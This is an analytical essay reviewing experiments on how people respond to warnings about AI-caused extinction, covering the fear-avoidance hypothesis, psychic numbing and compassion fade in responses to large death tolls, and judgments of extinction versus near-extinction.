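The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain about AI risk in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They were testing the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, that presented AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

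The existential headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. An average increase of 0.25 is what we would see if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest didn't change their ratings. If people responded to the threat of extinction by denying it, the headlines should have lowered the ratings.

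The third study also used a ten-point version of the question, on which the increase was 0.31, a smaller share of the scale. This increase was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had preregistered 69 across the three studies, so without a correction they could expect three or four significant results even if no headline had any effect.

The capability question asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this mixed up likelihood and impact, so they added one question about whether each outcome would occur within ten years and another about how significant its impact would be if it did. The added questions come close to measuring probability and severity separately. People in the third study considered existential harms less likely than immediate ones,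 but rated their impacts about the same.

Respondents gave human extinction impact ratings similar to those for biased decisions and lost jobs, but this doesn't mean they consider the harms equally bad. On a ten-point scale, someone who has already given mass unemployment an 8 can rate extinction at most two points higher, even if they think it is thousands of times worse.

The existential headlines did not consistently distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the third study, which had more participants, they rated it 0.11 points higher, well within the range expected by chance.

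In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that people are "much more worried about present risks posed by AI" than about future catastrophes. People who were avoiding the thought of extinction might well answer this way, but so would people who had thought about it and considered it unlikely within ten years, the period the likelihood question covered.

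### Fear, hope and credibility

Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the message. An experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation, which Johanna describes in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, deliberately varied how frightening the message was instead. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused only on the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

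The frightening article raised people's ratings of extinction risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, that is 27 people instead of 6. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk "extremely low". They were the most likely of the four groups to support a six-month pause in some AI development, and were more inclined than the control group to look for more information and talk to others about the risks.

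Denial should have produced the opposite result on nearly all of these measures, although the answers about seeking information were only stated intentions. Readers did rate the frightening article less credible than the more hopeful ones. This could reflect slight defensiveness, since people who want to dismiss a threat may well start by doubting its source, or it could be a fair response to a one-sided article. Whatever the cause, the effect was too weak to cancel the rise in perceived risk.

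In Johanna's statistical analysis, fear was the main route by which the article raised perceived risk. The design cannot establish this, because participants reported their emotions after reading, and someone persuaded that AI might kill everyone would naturally report fear. The articles differed in content as well as tone, and each tone had only one article. Johanna warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

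The hopeful article led to the highest average support for a federal agency to regulate AI, though not significantly higher than the other two articles. Its readers were more confident that regulation would work. Some people who fail to act on warnings may be like David in the earlier example, who perhaps gave nothing because he thought no gift would help. They would need evidence that a remedy works.

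### Experts and newcomers

AI specialists might react differently from the public because they already have views about the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, randomly assigned 111 AI experts to read one of four passages and asked for their opinions before and after. One passage, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described a vivid near-future scenario, and Field chose it partly for its emotional force. The baseline was a WIRED article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction.

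Field found a slight, inconclusive rise in concern. With about 28 experts per passage, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. It gives no sign that experts recoil from the subject when they have to read about it, but only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and experts who found the topic unbearable could have ignored the invitation.

It is easier to tell whether people change their minds only for good arguments when they differ in how much they already know. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes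 and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Using the midpoint of each range, Kestin and Soares calculated that the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because the middle respondent only had to move up one range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

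| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The four groups had started with similar estimates. If the event had worked mainly as a reminder of death, it is hard to see why people who knew the arguments well responded so much less, since they are mortal too. The pattern fits learning better than denial or fear, because people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. It also fits social pressure, because newcomers with no settled opinion may have been readier to give the answer that seemed expected that evening. The fall among self-described experts came from just two people.

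The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice among a sympathetic audience. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. Self-selection is a bigger problem for testing the avoidance hypothesis. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, and people who couldn't bear the thought of everyone dying had good reason to stay away from an event based on a book with that title.

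*AI X-risk in the News* reports similar before-and-after surveys of people who saw media items about AI and extinction. An item from The Economist raised the median level of concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a far larger increase than any in the experiments with separate control groups. That item may have been unusually persuasive, but people who rate their concern, read an alarming article and then rate their concern again can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see.

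### People who look away

None of these message studies found that a warning about extinction lowered the average estimate of the risk or concern about it. But all of them measured people who were shown the warning, so they missed anyone who avoids articles containing such warnings.

Suppose 1,000 people see a headline about AI and extinction, 100 of them read the article, and each reader raises their estimate of the risk by ten percentage points. The average across all 1,000 rises by one point. If the other 900 would have responded the same way, an experiment that made everyone read the article would produce an average rise of ten points. Both results would be correct, but a campaigner who relied on the experiment would expect ten times the effect that the article had on the whole group.

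The 900 people who skipped the article may have been frightened, bored or short of time. To test whether fear of death keeps readers away, researchers could let people choose between an article on extinction and an equally alarming one about a nonlethal harm, such as mass unemployment. If it does, fewer people should choose the extinction article, and the gap should widen among those who have just written about dying.

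### "We" and "I"

The wording of a message can also change how threatening AI seems. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025) links using "we" instead of "I" to seeing AI as more threatening. The proposed explanation is scope expansion. "We" presumably makes people think beyond themselves, and a technology that seems manageable for one person may look more dangerous when they consider everyone it could affect.

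This result fits poorly with the idea that AI warnings disturb people by reminding them of their own death. If that were the main reason, "I" should be at least as alarming as "we". The result also complicates the view of Trippenbach and colleagues that people engage best with information they can relate to themselves, although "we" includes the reader, and a threat can seem greater without moving anyone to act. The study concerns the threat of AI in general, so it doesn't show whether the same wording would change anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

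People can also come to see AI as an existential threat without hearing a warning about death. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* reports that this happened when people learned about social media platforms where AI agents talk to one another without direct human involvement. The effect was stronger among heavy users of AI, which suggests that enthusiasm for a technology does not always protect people from bad news about it.

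### Does the fear of death explain the lack of a mass movement?

Trippenbach and colleagues focus more on action than belief. They ask why years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement for AI regulation, and the first barrier they name is "mortality avoidance". This can explain the public's inaction only if a slogan about extinction makes readers think of their own death, that thought triggers a defence, the defence is to dismiss the message, and dismissing it keeps them from acting.

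For these steps they cite terror management theory, research on people's reluctance to discuss death even with those they love, and a study of advertising in which reminders of death made people resist change. None of this evidence concerns AI. Rihs and colleagues give some support to the first step, since their apocalyptic video brought death to mind when combined with a reminder. The second step depends on effects that large replications have failed to find. The third step conflicts with the finding that warnings of extinction made people take the risk more seriously in the experiments on AI messages, and the last step remains an assumption.

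Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make Americans most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk was the weakest theme overall, ranking last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

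This evidence helps campaigners choose a theme, but it doesn't show that extinction messages put people off, because participants only compared messages with one another. Some theme had to come last, even if all 18 messages would have made people more willing to act than no message would. The test also didn't measure death anxiety or how likely people thought extinction was.

The rest of the ranking fits mortality avoidance poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also threaten mass death, did better than messages about inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to worries about global security. The public also evidently did not avoid stories because someone had died in them. In focus groups on the theme of children, people kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. Online searches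 for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories about such deaths appeared in August 2025.

A defender of terror management theory could reasonably answer that the death of someone else's child doesn't remind people of their own death. But the difference between extinction and the stories about teenagers could just as well lie in how concrete they are. The stories had names, grieving parents and an identifiable product. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves emphasize concreteness in their recommendations for messages, and it explains their results without terror management theory.

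Their suggestion that much of the public may be unable to engage with the idea of extinction must also account for the many people who already expect the world to end. Matthew Billet, the lead author of research described in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, calls this belief "surprisingly common across America" and argues that it influences how people respond to global threats. These people can think about the end of the world, although many may have in mind a religious ending followed by salvation, which would be easier to contemplate than extinction by AI.

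### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to have reminded people of death and then measured their judgment of AI risk. Terror management researchers remind people of death and then ask them about essays, offenders and patriotism, while researchers who study AI messages ask about AI risk without a death reminder.

In the nearest experiment on another global threat, *The Existential Threat of Climate Change*, King and Williamson (2024) gave a college-age sample of 273 reminders of death and of climate change. Both kinds of reminder made participants less favourable to protecting the environment and more hostile towards outsiders. Supporters of the avoidance hypothesis could cite this result. If the same happened with AI, warnings about extinction could weaken support for preventing it.

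This result is limited evidence about how people judge risk. It comes from a conference poster with a modest sample, and the study measured environmental attitudes rather than estimates of danger. A student could become less willing to give up flying while believing as firmly as before that the climate is in trouble.

*Death and end times* (2018) comes closer in one respect, because it combined a death reminder with questions about whether the world will end, but the questions were about religious prophecy. According to terror management theory, awareness of death draws people to beliefs that promise some way of transcending it, and a prophecy of the last days usually comes with such a promise. Extinction by AI offers no afterlife, so a death reminder could strengthen belief in the prophecy while leaving estimates of AI risk unchanged or lowering them.

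A direct test of denial could combine the two methods. Half the participants would write about their own death and half about dental pain. Within each half, some would read an article on extinction by AI and others an equally well-supported article on mass unemployment caused by AI. Everyone would then estimate the probability of extinction. If denial affects these estimates, writing about death should lower them more among people who read about extinction than among people who read about unemployment.

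Suppose the reminder lowered the average estimate by two percentage points among readers of the extinction article and had no effect on the others. If answers varied as much as in the earlier calculation, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is twice as many per group as before and roughly 7,000 people in all, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three studies of headlines.

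## Counting lives: experiments on the number of victims

People might respond weakly to the prospect of extinction because the number of deaths is too large to feel, whether or not the thought of dying frightens them. Since the early 1990s, economists and psychologists have studied how the number of lives at stake affects people's responses, usually by asking how much they would give to save more or fewer lives. They have reported three patterns, which are easy to confuse because all three are called "numbing".

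Suppose a charity asks some people to help 1 child, others to help 10 and others to help 100. If the average gifts are $10, $20 and $40, the response grows, but much more slowly than the number of children. If everyone gives $10, the response is flat. If the gifts are $10, $8 and $6, the response falls, a pattern called compassion fade. People whose response grows slowly will still do more about a larger disaster, but people whose compassion fades will do less, so a warning that mentioned fewer deaths might move them more.

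### A power function for lives

Carla's figure in the earlier example came from a power function, which for lives is

value = N^b

where N is the number of lives and b is an exponent that psychologists estimate from people's answers. An exponent of 1 counts every life equally, 0 makes the response flat, and a negative exponent makes it fall. The charity's gifts of $10, $20 and $40 correspond to a b of about 0.3, because 10^0.3 is about 2, so the gift doubles each time the number of children rises tenfold.

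Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, 8,000 times as many as a disaster that kills 1 million. How much worse it seems depends heavily on b:

| Exponent b | How many times as bad 8 billion deaths seem as 1 million |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 89 |
| 0.3 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.4 |

A person with an exponent of 0.3 would consider a 1% chance of extinction about as bad as a 15% chance of a disaster that killed a million people. Someone who counted all lives equally would consider the same 1% chance as bad as 80 such disasters happening for certain.

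The formula also makes the value of one life depend on how many others are in danger. If b is 0.3, saving one of a million people in danger is worth about a fifty-thousandth as much as saving someone who is the only one in danger. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, calls this way of valuing lives deeply incoherent, since we protect a person vigorously when only their life is at risk and much less when a larger tragedy endangers them.

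The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, but it has some basis in data. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) cites an experiment in which people judged the death tolls of wars and the exponent was 0.32. According to the paper, this means a war with nine times as many deaths seemed about three times as great. That would require an exponent of 0.5, and with 0.32 the larger war would seem only about twice as great. When the experimenters presented the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, so people responded almost in proportion. An exponent that changes this much with the wording can't be a fixed property of the mind. No war has killed billions of people, so nobody knows whether the curve continues that far.

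### Two hundred thousand birds

The best-known example of a flat response comes from research that followed the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Exxon, which owned the tanker, faced claims for the value people place on nature even if they never visit it. Economists estimate this value with contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something with no market price. Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to test the method.

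Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, used questionnaires to ask 1,205 people in two shopping malls near Atlanta what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds died. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in whether the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. People offered essentially the same amount in all three. Yudkowsky, who uses the experiment in his chapter on judging global risks, gives the averages as $80, $78 and $88.

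Exxon stood to gain from a result that discredited the method, but Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. The team left out 29% of the answers, including refusals to give a number, zeros given in protest, and extreme sums. They report that other ways of cleaning the data made no real difference. In a companion experiment with 1,607 people, one group offered to pay more on average to reduce the damage from small oil spills than another group offered for all spills, large and small.

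Limited budgets don't explain why the averages barely moved. Even among people who value every bird equally, few who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds can pay $8,000 to save 200,000, but most could pay $160. A better explanation is that each respondent saw only one number. Someone who doesn't know how many birds migrate each year can't easily tell whether 20,000 is a lot. Kevin Boyle, one of the original team, similarly argues in a foreword to the second edition that the survey required a consistency that markets never do, because shoppers see the alternatives side by side. This explanation is weaker for extinction, because everyone understands what it means for all people to die.

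The spill survey also gives a reason not to take the dollar amounts literally. When the researchers asked people whether they would pay $1,000, 34% agreed, but only 3% of those who named their own figure went that high. A flat average is therefore better evidence of how people respond to numbers than of what a bird is worth to them.

### Saving 4,500 people

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran experiments that varied the number of people in danger but kept the number saved the same. In 1994, when more than a million people had fled Rwanda, the researchers asked 54 American students to imagine that they were officials in a small country. The students compared aid programmes with projects to improve roads or create jobs at home. Each aid programme would provide clean water in a camp of 11,000 or 250,000 refugees and save 4,500 of them from cholera. The students rated the programme for the smaller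 camp more favourably. When the researchers asked directly where it was better to save the 4,500, 44% chose the smaller camp, 14% chose the larger one and 42% had no preference.

In another experiment, students decided whether to send a plane that could purify enough water to keep 1,500 people alive. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send the plane 93% of the time when the camp was small, but only 59% when it was large.

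Students discounted aid to large camps just as heavily when the camps already had 93% of the water they needed. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues included these camps to test a practical defense of the students' choices, that a little water in a huge, desperate camp might start a riot and that the people it saved might soon catch the disease again. A riot was much less likely in a camp that already had most of its water.

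A simpler explanation is that people respond to the proportion of lives they can save. When 165 students were asked how many lives a new treatment must save to deserve $10 million, 65% set a higher number when the disease killed more people. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number whatever the disease, with a median of 100. But when the researchers showed three treatments side by side and stated how many people each would save, most students chose the one that would save the most. Comparing treatments directly seems to correct much of the error.

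Later attempts to repeat the camp experiments had mixed results. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) collected data from 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They measured effects by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for after setting other factors aside. In the original plane experiment, the size of the camp had a very large effect of 0.55, and Ziano and colleagues found effects of 0.62 and 0.24 in the same direction. The original comparison with projects at home had produced an effect of 0.14, but all three replications found the opposite preference, with people preferring to save 4,500 lives in the larger camp (effects of 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13).

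The reversal may depend on what people were comparing. Next to a plan for better roads, a camp of 250,000 people may look like the bigger emergency, while someone who rates one camp after another may notice how little of the need a single plane can meet. Whatever the reason, the same numbers made people less responsive in one procedure and more responsive in another, so nobody can predict the reaction to an extinction warning from the size of the death toll alone.

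Where people do judge by proportion, they could value measures against extinction either more or less. A plan that prevents extinction saves everyone, which is the highest possible proportion. But most real proposals would only make extinction somewhat less likely. A measure that lowers the probability from 10% to 9.9% saves 8 million lives on average, yet it may seem trivial because it removes only a hundredth of the danger. A campaigner could describe this measure by the lives saved or by the share of the danger removed.

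### One child or eight

Proportion may also explain why a single person in trouble attracts so much help. Jenni and Loewenstein studied the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to do more for identified victims than for an equal number of unnamed or statistical ones. They concluded that the main reason was the high proportion of those at risk who could be saved. If one girl has fallen down a well, rescuing her saves everyone at risk.

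Compassion fade is a more surprising claim, because it implies that adding a second victim can reduce the total help. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) showed Swedish students a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl threatened by hunger, or Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, or both. Students said how much of 70 kronor they would give, and the average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the pair. When other students decided about 70 kronor they had just earned, the averages were closer, at 24.5 and 21.5. This smaller difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

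A further 107 students saw one, two or eight children and gave 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor respectively. While they looked at the photographs, sensors recorded activity in the muscle that pulls the cheek into a smile. The muscle was most active when students saw a single child, which Västfjäll and colleagues took as a sign that helping one child felt better. In another experiment, students offered 31.8 kronor to one child and 20.0 to eight unrelated children, but 32.1 when the eight appeared in one photograph as a family. Students seem to have responded to the number of separate things they had to think about, and to have treated the family as a single thing.

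To look for the effect in decisions about deaths, the researchers also asked 559 American students to choose between two responses to a train leaking poison gas. One would kill either 40 or 60 people, with equal probability. The other would kill either 150 people or nobody, and about half the students chose it. In another version, the best outcome of the riskier plan was the death of one named engineer, John Davis. Only 34% chose that plan, although its expected death toll had barely changed. Västfjäll and colleagues attribute the drop to the effect of a single identified victim. But this version also removed the chance that everyone would live, which many students had given as their reason for taking the risk. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by testing a version in which the one victim was unnamed.

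Several larger studies have found no advantage for a single victim. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) points to flaws in a famous experiment from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), in which people gave more to one named child than to millions of people described by statistics. The appeal for the child included a photograph, a story and an explanation of how the money would help. The statistical appeal had none of these, and it covered adults as well as children.

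Hart and colleagues wrote matching appeals for poor mothers in the United States or Kenya. Each appeal featured one woman, five women, statistics about millions, or both the statistics and one woman. Among 924 Americans, the number of women made no significant difference. A second study, with 1,085 people, compared appeals about one person with appeals that used statistics, varied the pictures separately, and also found no difference.

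Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the experiment by Small and her co-authors and found no identifiable victim effect. Their partial eta squared was 0.000, with a confidence interval that reached only 0.003, which rules out anything but a tiny effect. If donors give as much to one child as to millions of people, their donations don't increase with the number of victims, so the null result doesn't show that people responded sensibly to the numbers.

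An effect that Kogut and Ritov reported in 2005 also nearly disappeared in replication. They told Israeli students that either one sick child or a group of eight needed an expensive treatment. How much names and photographs raised the students' offers depended on whether there was one child or eight, with an effect size of 0.062. A 2024 replication with 1,835 Americans found an effect size of 0.001. The number of children by itself explained about 0.2% of the variation in offers. One weakness of the replication is that it capped offers at $5 and many people offered the full amount, which left little room to give more to one group than to another.

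A 2019 meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues supported compassion fade, but it predates the replications of the 2020s, and publication bias may have inflated its average effect. An earlier review by Lee and Feeley had found a correlation of only 0.05 for the related identifiable victim effect. That correlation fell to 0.002 when Maier and colleagues corrected the data for publication bias.

On balance, the evidence that total help falls as the number of victims rises from one to eight is poor. The evidence that help fails to rise in proportion to the number of victims is much stronger, and even most of the failed replications add to it. An explanation of weak responses to extinction should therefore start from the finding that help grows slowly or stays flat as the number of victims rises. Even if the fall were real, it would describe how donors react to photographs of a few children, and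 it might not apply to extinction because nobody could look at photographs of 8 billion people.

The experiments also mostly measured donations, whereas reducing extinction risk depends largely on policy. In earlier research that Hart and colleagues review, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that Americans were more willing to support welfare programmes after learning about poverty in general than after reading about one poor person. Hart had similarly found that a story about many polar bears in danger increased support for climate policy more than a story about one bear did. People may think of donating when they read about one victim, but of government action when they read about many.

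### Limits of feeling or deliberate damping

Researchers who believe in compassion fade disagree about its cause. Slovic and Västfjäll think that attention and feeling have a limited capacity. We can form a clear picture of one child and care about her, but we can't do this for eight children at once. Cameron and Payne proposed in 2011 that a large group stirs strong feelings, or would if people let it. People foresee that helping so many will be expensive and distressing, so they deliberately suppress the emotion. Only this second account resembles the avoidance hypothesis, but in it people are protecting themselves from the expense and distress of compassion, not from the thought of their own death.

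Cameron and Payne tested their idea on 120 people, who read about either one child or eight children in Darfur. Some of them knew they would later be asked how much they would donate. If feeling has a limit, eight children should arouse less compassion than one whether or not anyone mentions money. If people suppress their feelings to avoid the cost of donating, compassion should drop only when they expect to be asked for money. Compassion was lower for eight children than for one only among people who expected to be asked. Among the others, it was higher for the eight.

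*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) identifies several weaknesses in this experiment. Each of the four groups had only about 30 people. The questionnaire that measured compassion also asked how appropriate it was to give money to the children, so even people who had heard nothing about donations may have thought about donating.

A replication with 1,177 Americans produced a different result. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request. The effect size was 0.020 for the number of children and 0.000 for its interaction with the expectation of a request. Seeing eight children also worsened participants' mood more than seeing one did.

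Some of the team worked at the same institutions as Slovic and Västfjäll, who favour the rival explanation that people's capacity to feel is limited. But the result is a problem for that explanation too, because compassion didn't collapse in this study and so there was no collapse to explain. The experiment does remove the best direct evidence in this literature that people deliberately damp their response to mass suffering to protect themselves.

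Västfjäll and colleagues had another argument against damping. If people were suppressing distress, signs of distress should have weakened as the number of children rose. But the frowning muscle was no less active for eight children than for one, while the smiling muscle became less active. On this view, people gave less to eight children because they expected less pleasure from helping them. The argument is reasonable, but the larger studies did not find the decline in giving that it is meant to explain.

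Another explanation, proposed in a British Academy article on people's sensitivity to death tolls, is that we judge a disaster by comparing it with others we have heard of. This explanation doesn't assume that people have a limited capacity for feeling or want to avoid feeling. Because most deadly events kill very few people, a rise from 2 deaths to 20 moves a disaster above many remembered events, while a rise from 1 million to 2 million moves it above hardly any. People should then respond strongly to differences between small tolls and weakly to differences between large ones.

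If this explanation is correct, people who are used to hearing about mass deaths should distinguish better between large disasters. It would also mean that any catastrophe deadlier than the worst one a person remembers would go to the top of their ranking. Someone willing to think about both 500 million deaths and the extinction of all 8 billion people could then see them as equally bad.

### Headlines in a brain scanner

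Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, tested how the brain responds to the number of people in danger. They scanned the brains of 25 people living in Britain while showing them 200 short headlines based on real events. Each headline included a country, a threat to people's lives and the number of people threatened, from one to tens of thousands. After two seconds, the word "alive" or "dead" appeared. In other trials, participants risked losing credits that served as lottery entries.

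When credits were at stake, some brain regions responded more strongly to larger numbers. When British lives were at stake, no region did, and many responded less. For lives abroad, most of the regions that responded did so weakly to one person, more strongly to between 2 and 500, and weakly again to more than 500. One region near the right temple, which researchers associate with taking another person's point of view, was sensitive to the number of lives both in Britain and abroad. Perhaps participants imagined the situation of a single victim in Britain but could not imagine that of ten thousand.

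The weaker brain response to large numbers of victims looks like compassion fade, but other results from the same participants complicate this interpretation. They rated headlines about larger numbers of victims as more upsetting. In three regions that Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler had chosen in advance for their link with feeling others' pain, the difference between the response to deaths and to survivals grew with the number of victims. The weaker response appeared while participants were reading about a risk, before they knew the outcome. A region can also respond less because a headline is harder to picture, so the scans do not measure compassion directly. The researchers tested for an inverted U only after seeing signs of it in their data, so the pattern still needs independent confirmation.

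The participants also played a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several flood-protection projects. For projects in Britain, they allocated an average of £13,175 to save one person and about £76,000 to save 10,812. A power curve through these two points has an exponent of about 0.19, lower than the exponent for war deaths. The spending limit explains part of this, because nobody could allocate 10,000 times as much to the larger group. But very few participants reached the limit for small groups, and even there the amount rose slowly, to about £23,000 for 32 people. Spending increased over the whole range, although the response in the scanner fell. If weaker brain responses reflect weaker feeling, people partly make up for it when they deliberate.

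### Threats to one's own town

In all of these experiments, participants were safe and the victims were birds, refugees or strangers. Extinction would kill the person judging it and everyone they know. *The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) came closer to this situation by asking people how afraid they would be of a disaster in their own town.

In the first of nine experiments by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 83 Spanish students read that an unknown disease would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week. On a scale from 0 to 10, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but no higher for 1,000 than for 100. The researchers found the same pattern for a factory accident and an earthquake. They also asked people how many deaths it would take to make them as frightened as possible, and the median answer was 100.

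They explain this by the size of people's social circles. Few people stay in regular contact with more than 100 or 200 others, and for our distant ancestors the loss of that circle could have been fatal. A disaster that kills 100 people could wipe out everyone who matters to a person, so one that kills 1,000 adds little to the fear. Participants in one experiment had a median circle of 77 people, which fits the idea. But the size of a person's circle was only weakly correlated (0.11) with the number of deaths they found most frightening. That correlation could easily be due to chance, and the evolutionary part of the explanation remains a guess.

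The plateau itself doesn't depend on that guess. People could tell 100 from 1,000, since they rated 1,000 as a clearly larger number and said losing €1,000 would upset them more than losing €100. The average fear of 100 deaths never exceeded 8, so the scale still had room for higher ratings, though some individuals must have reached the top.

Two of the experiments were too small to show much, with only 30 participants each, or about ten for each death toll. In the factory accident study, fear rose by 1.6 points between 10 and 100 deaths, with a standard error of 1.11. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero describe this rise as significant, but it doesn't reach the usual threshold. The first experiment's data are also consistent with a further rise of about one point between 100 and 1,000 deaths. The best evidence for a plateau comes from a later experiment with 138 students. Fear was 0.3 points lower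 for 1,000 deaths than for 100, and a rise of more than about a third of a point is unlikely.

The pattern depended on who was in danger. Ninety students in Germany imagined the disease killing people in Germany, Egyptians in Egypt or German tourists in Egypt. Their fear was greater at 100 deaths than at 10 only when the victims were in Germany. When the victims were Egyptians, fear averaged 3.5, compared with 5.6 for people in Germany, and did not change significantly with the number of deaths. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero conclude that dread of a threat to one's own community differs from the numbing found in charity experiments.

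Fear of a threat to one's own community seems more relevant to extinction than willingness to donate to other people, because extinction would threaten everyone, including the donors. The experiments also measured fear directly instead of inferring it from donations, which matters because the avoidance hypothesis is about fear. If the plateau continues to 8 billion deaths, the thought of extinction should be about as frightening as the thought of an epidemic that kills 100 people in one's town. People do think about epidemics, so the size of extinction would give them no special reason to avoid thinking about it.

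The plateau is also very different from numbness in Lifton's sense, because a person on it is more frightened than someone who expects ten deaths. That person's fear just stops growing as the number of deaths rises. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero advise people who want to draw attention to a deadly risk to stress that it could kill at least 100 people. Their results suggest that once a campaigner has convinced readers that AI could destroy their community, adding that it could also destroy every other community would frighten them little more.

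The largest disaster in these experiments still leaves most people alive. In a town of 100,000, a disease that kills 1,000 gives each resident a 99% chance of surviving, so participants could reasonably hope to be among the survivors. Extinction would remove that hope and also end humanity's future. A count of deaths does not include the loss of that future, and people may judge it separately when they compare extinction with a catastrophe that a few survive.

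## Is extinction judged worse than near-extinction?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the first two differed more than the last two. Parfit thought the opposite, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might then have a very long future, which extinction would prevent.

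*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction on about 2,500 people drawn from the British public, the American public and Oxford students. It replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations, and lowered the near-extinction death toll to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater: between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

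In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and on average they rated how strongly it needs to be prevented at 6.0 out of 7. But when the British participants compared the three outcomes without further prompting, only 23% found extinction uniquely bad.

The majority's answer isn't a sign of numbness. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who considered only an accurate count of the deaths would say that the first 6.4 billion make the greater difference, and so would someone whose feelings barely rise after the first million.

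### Five versions of the question

To find out why so few people found extinction uniquely bad, Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different versions of the comparison. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
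| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
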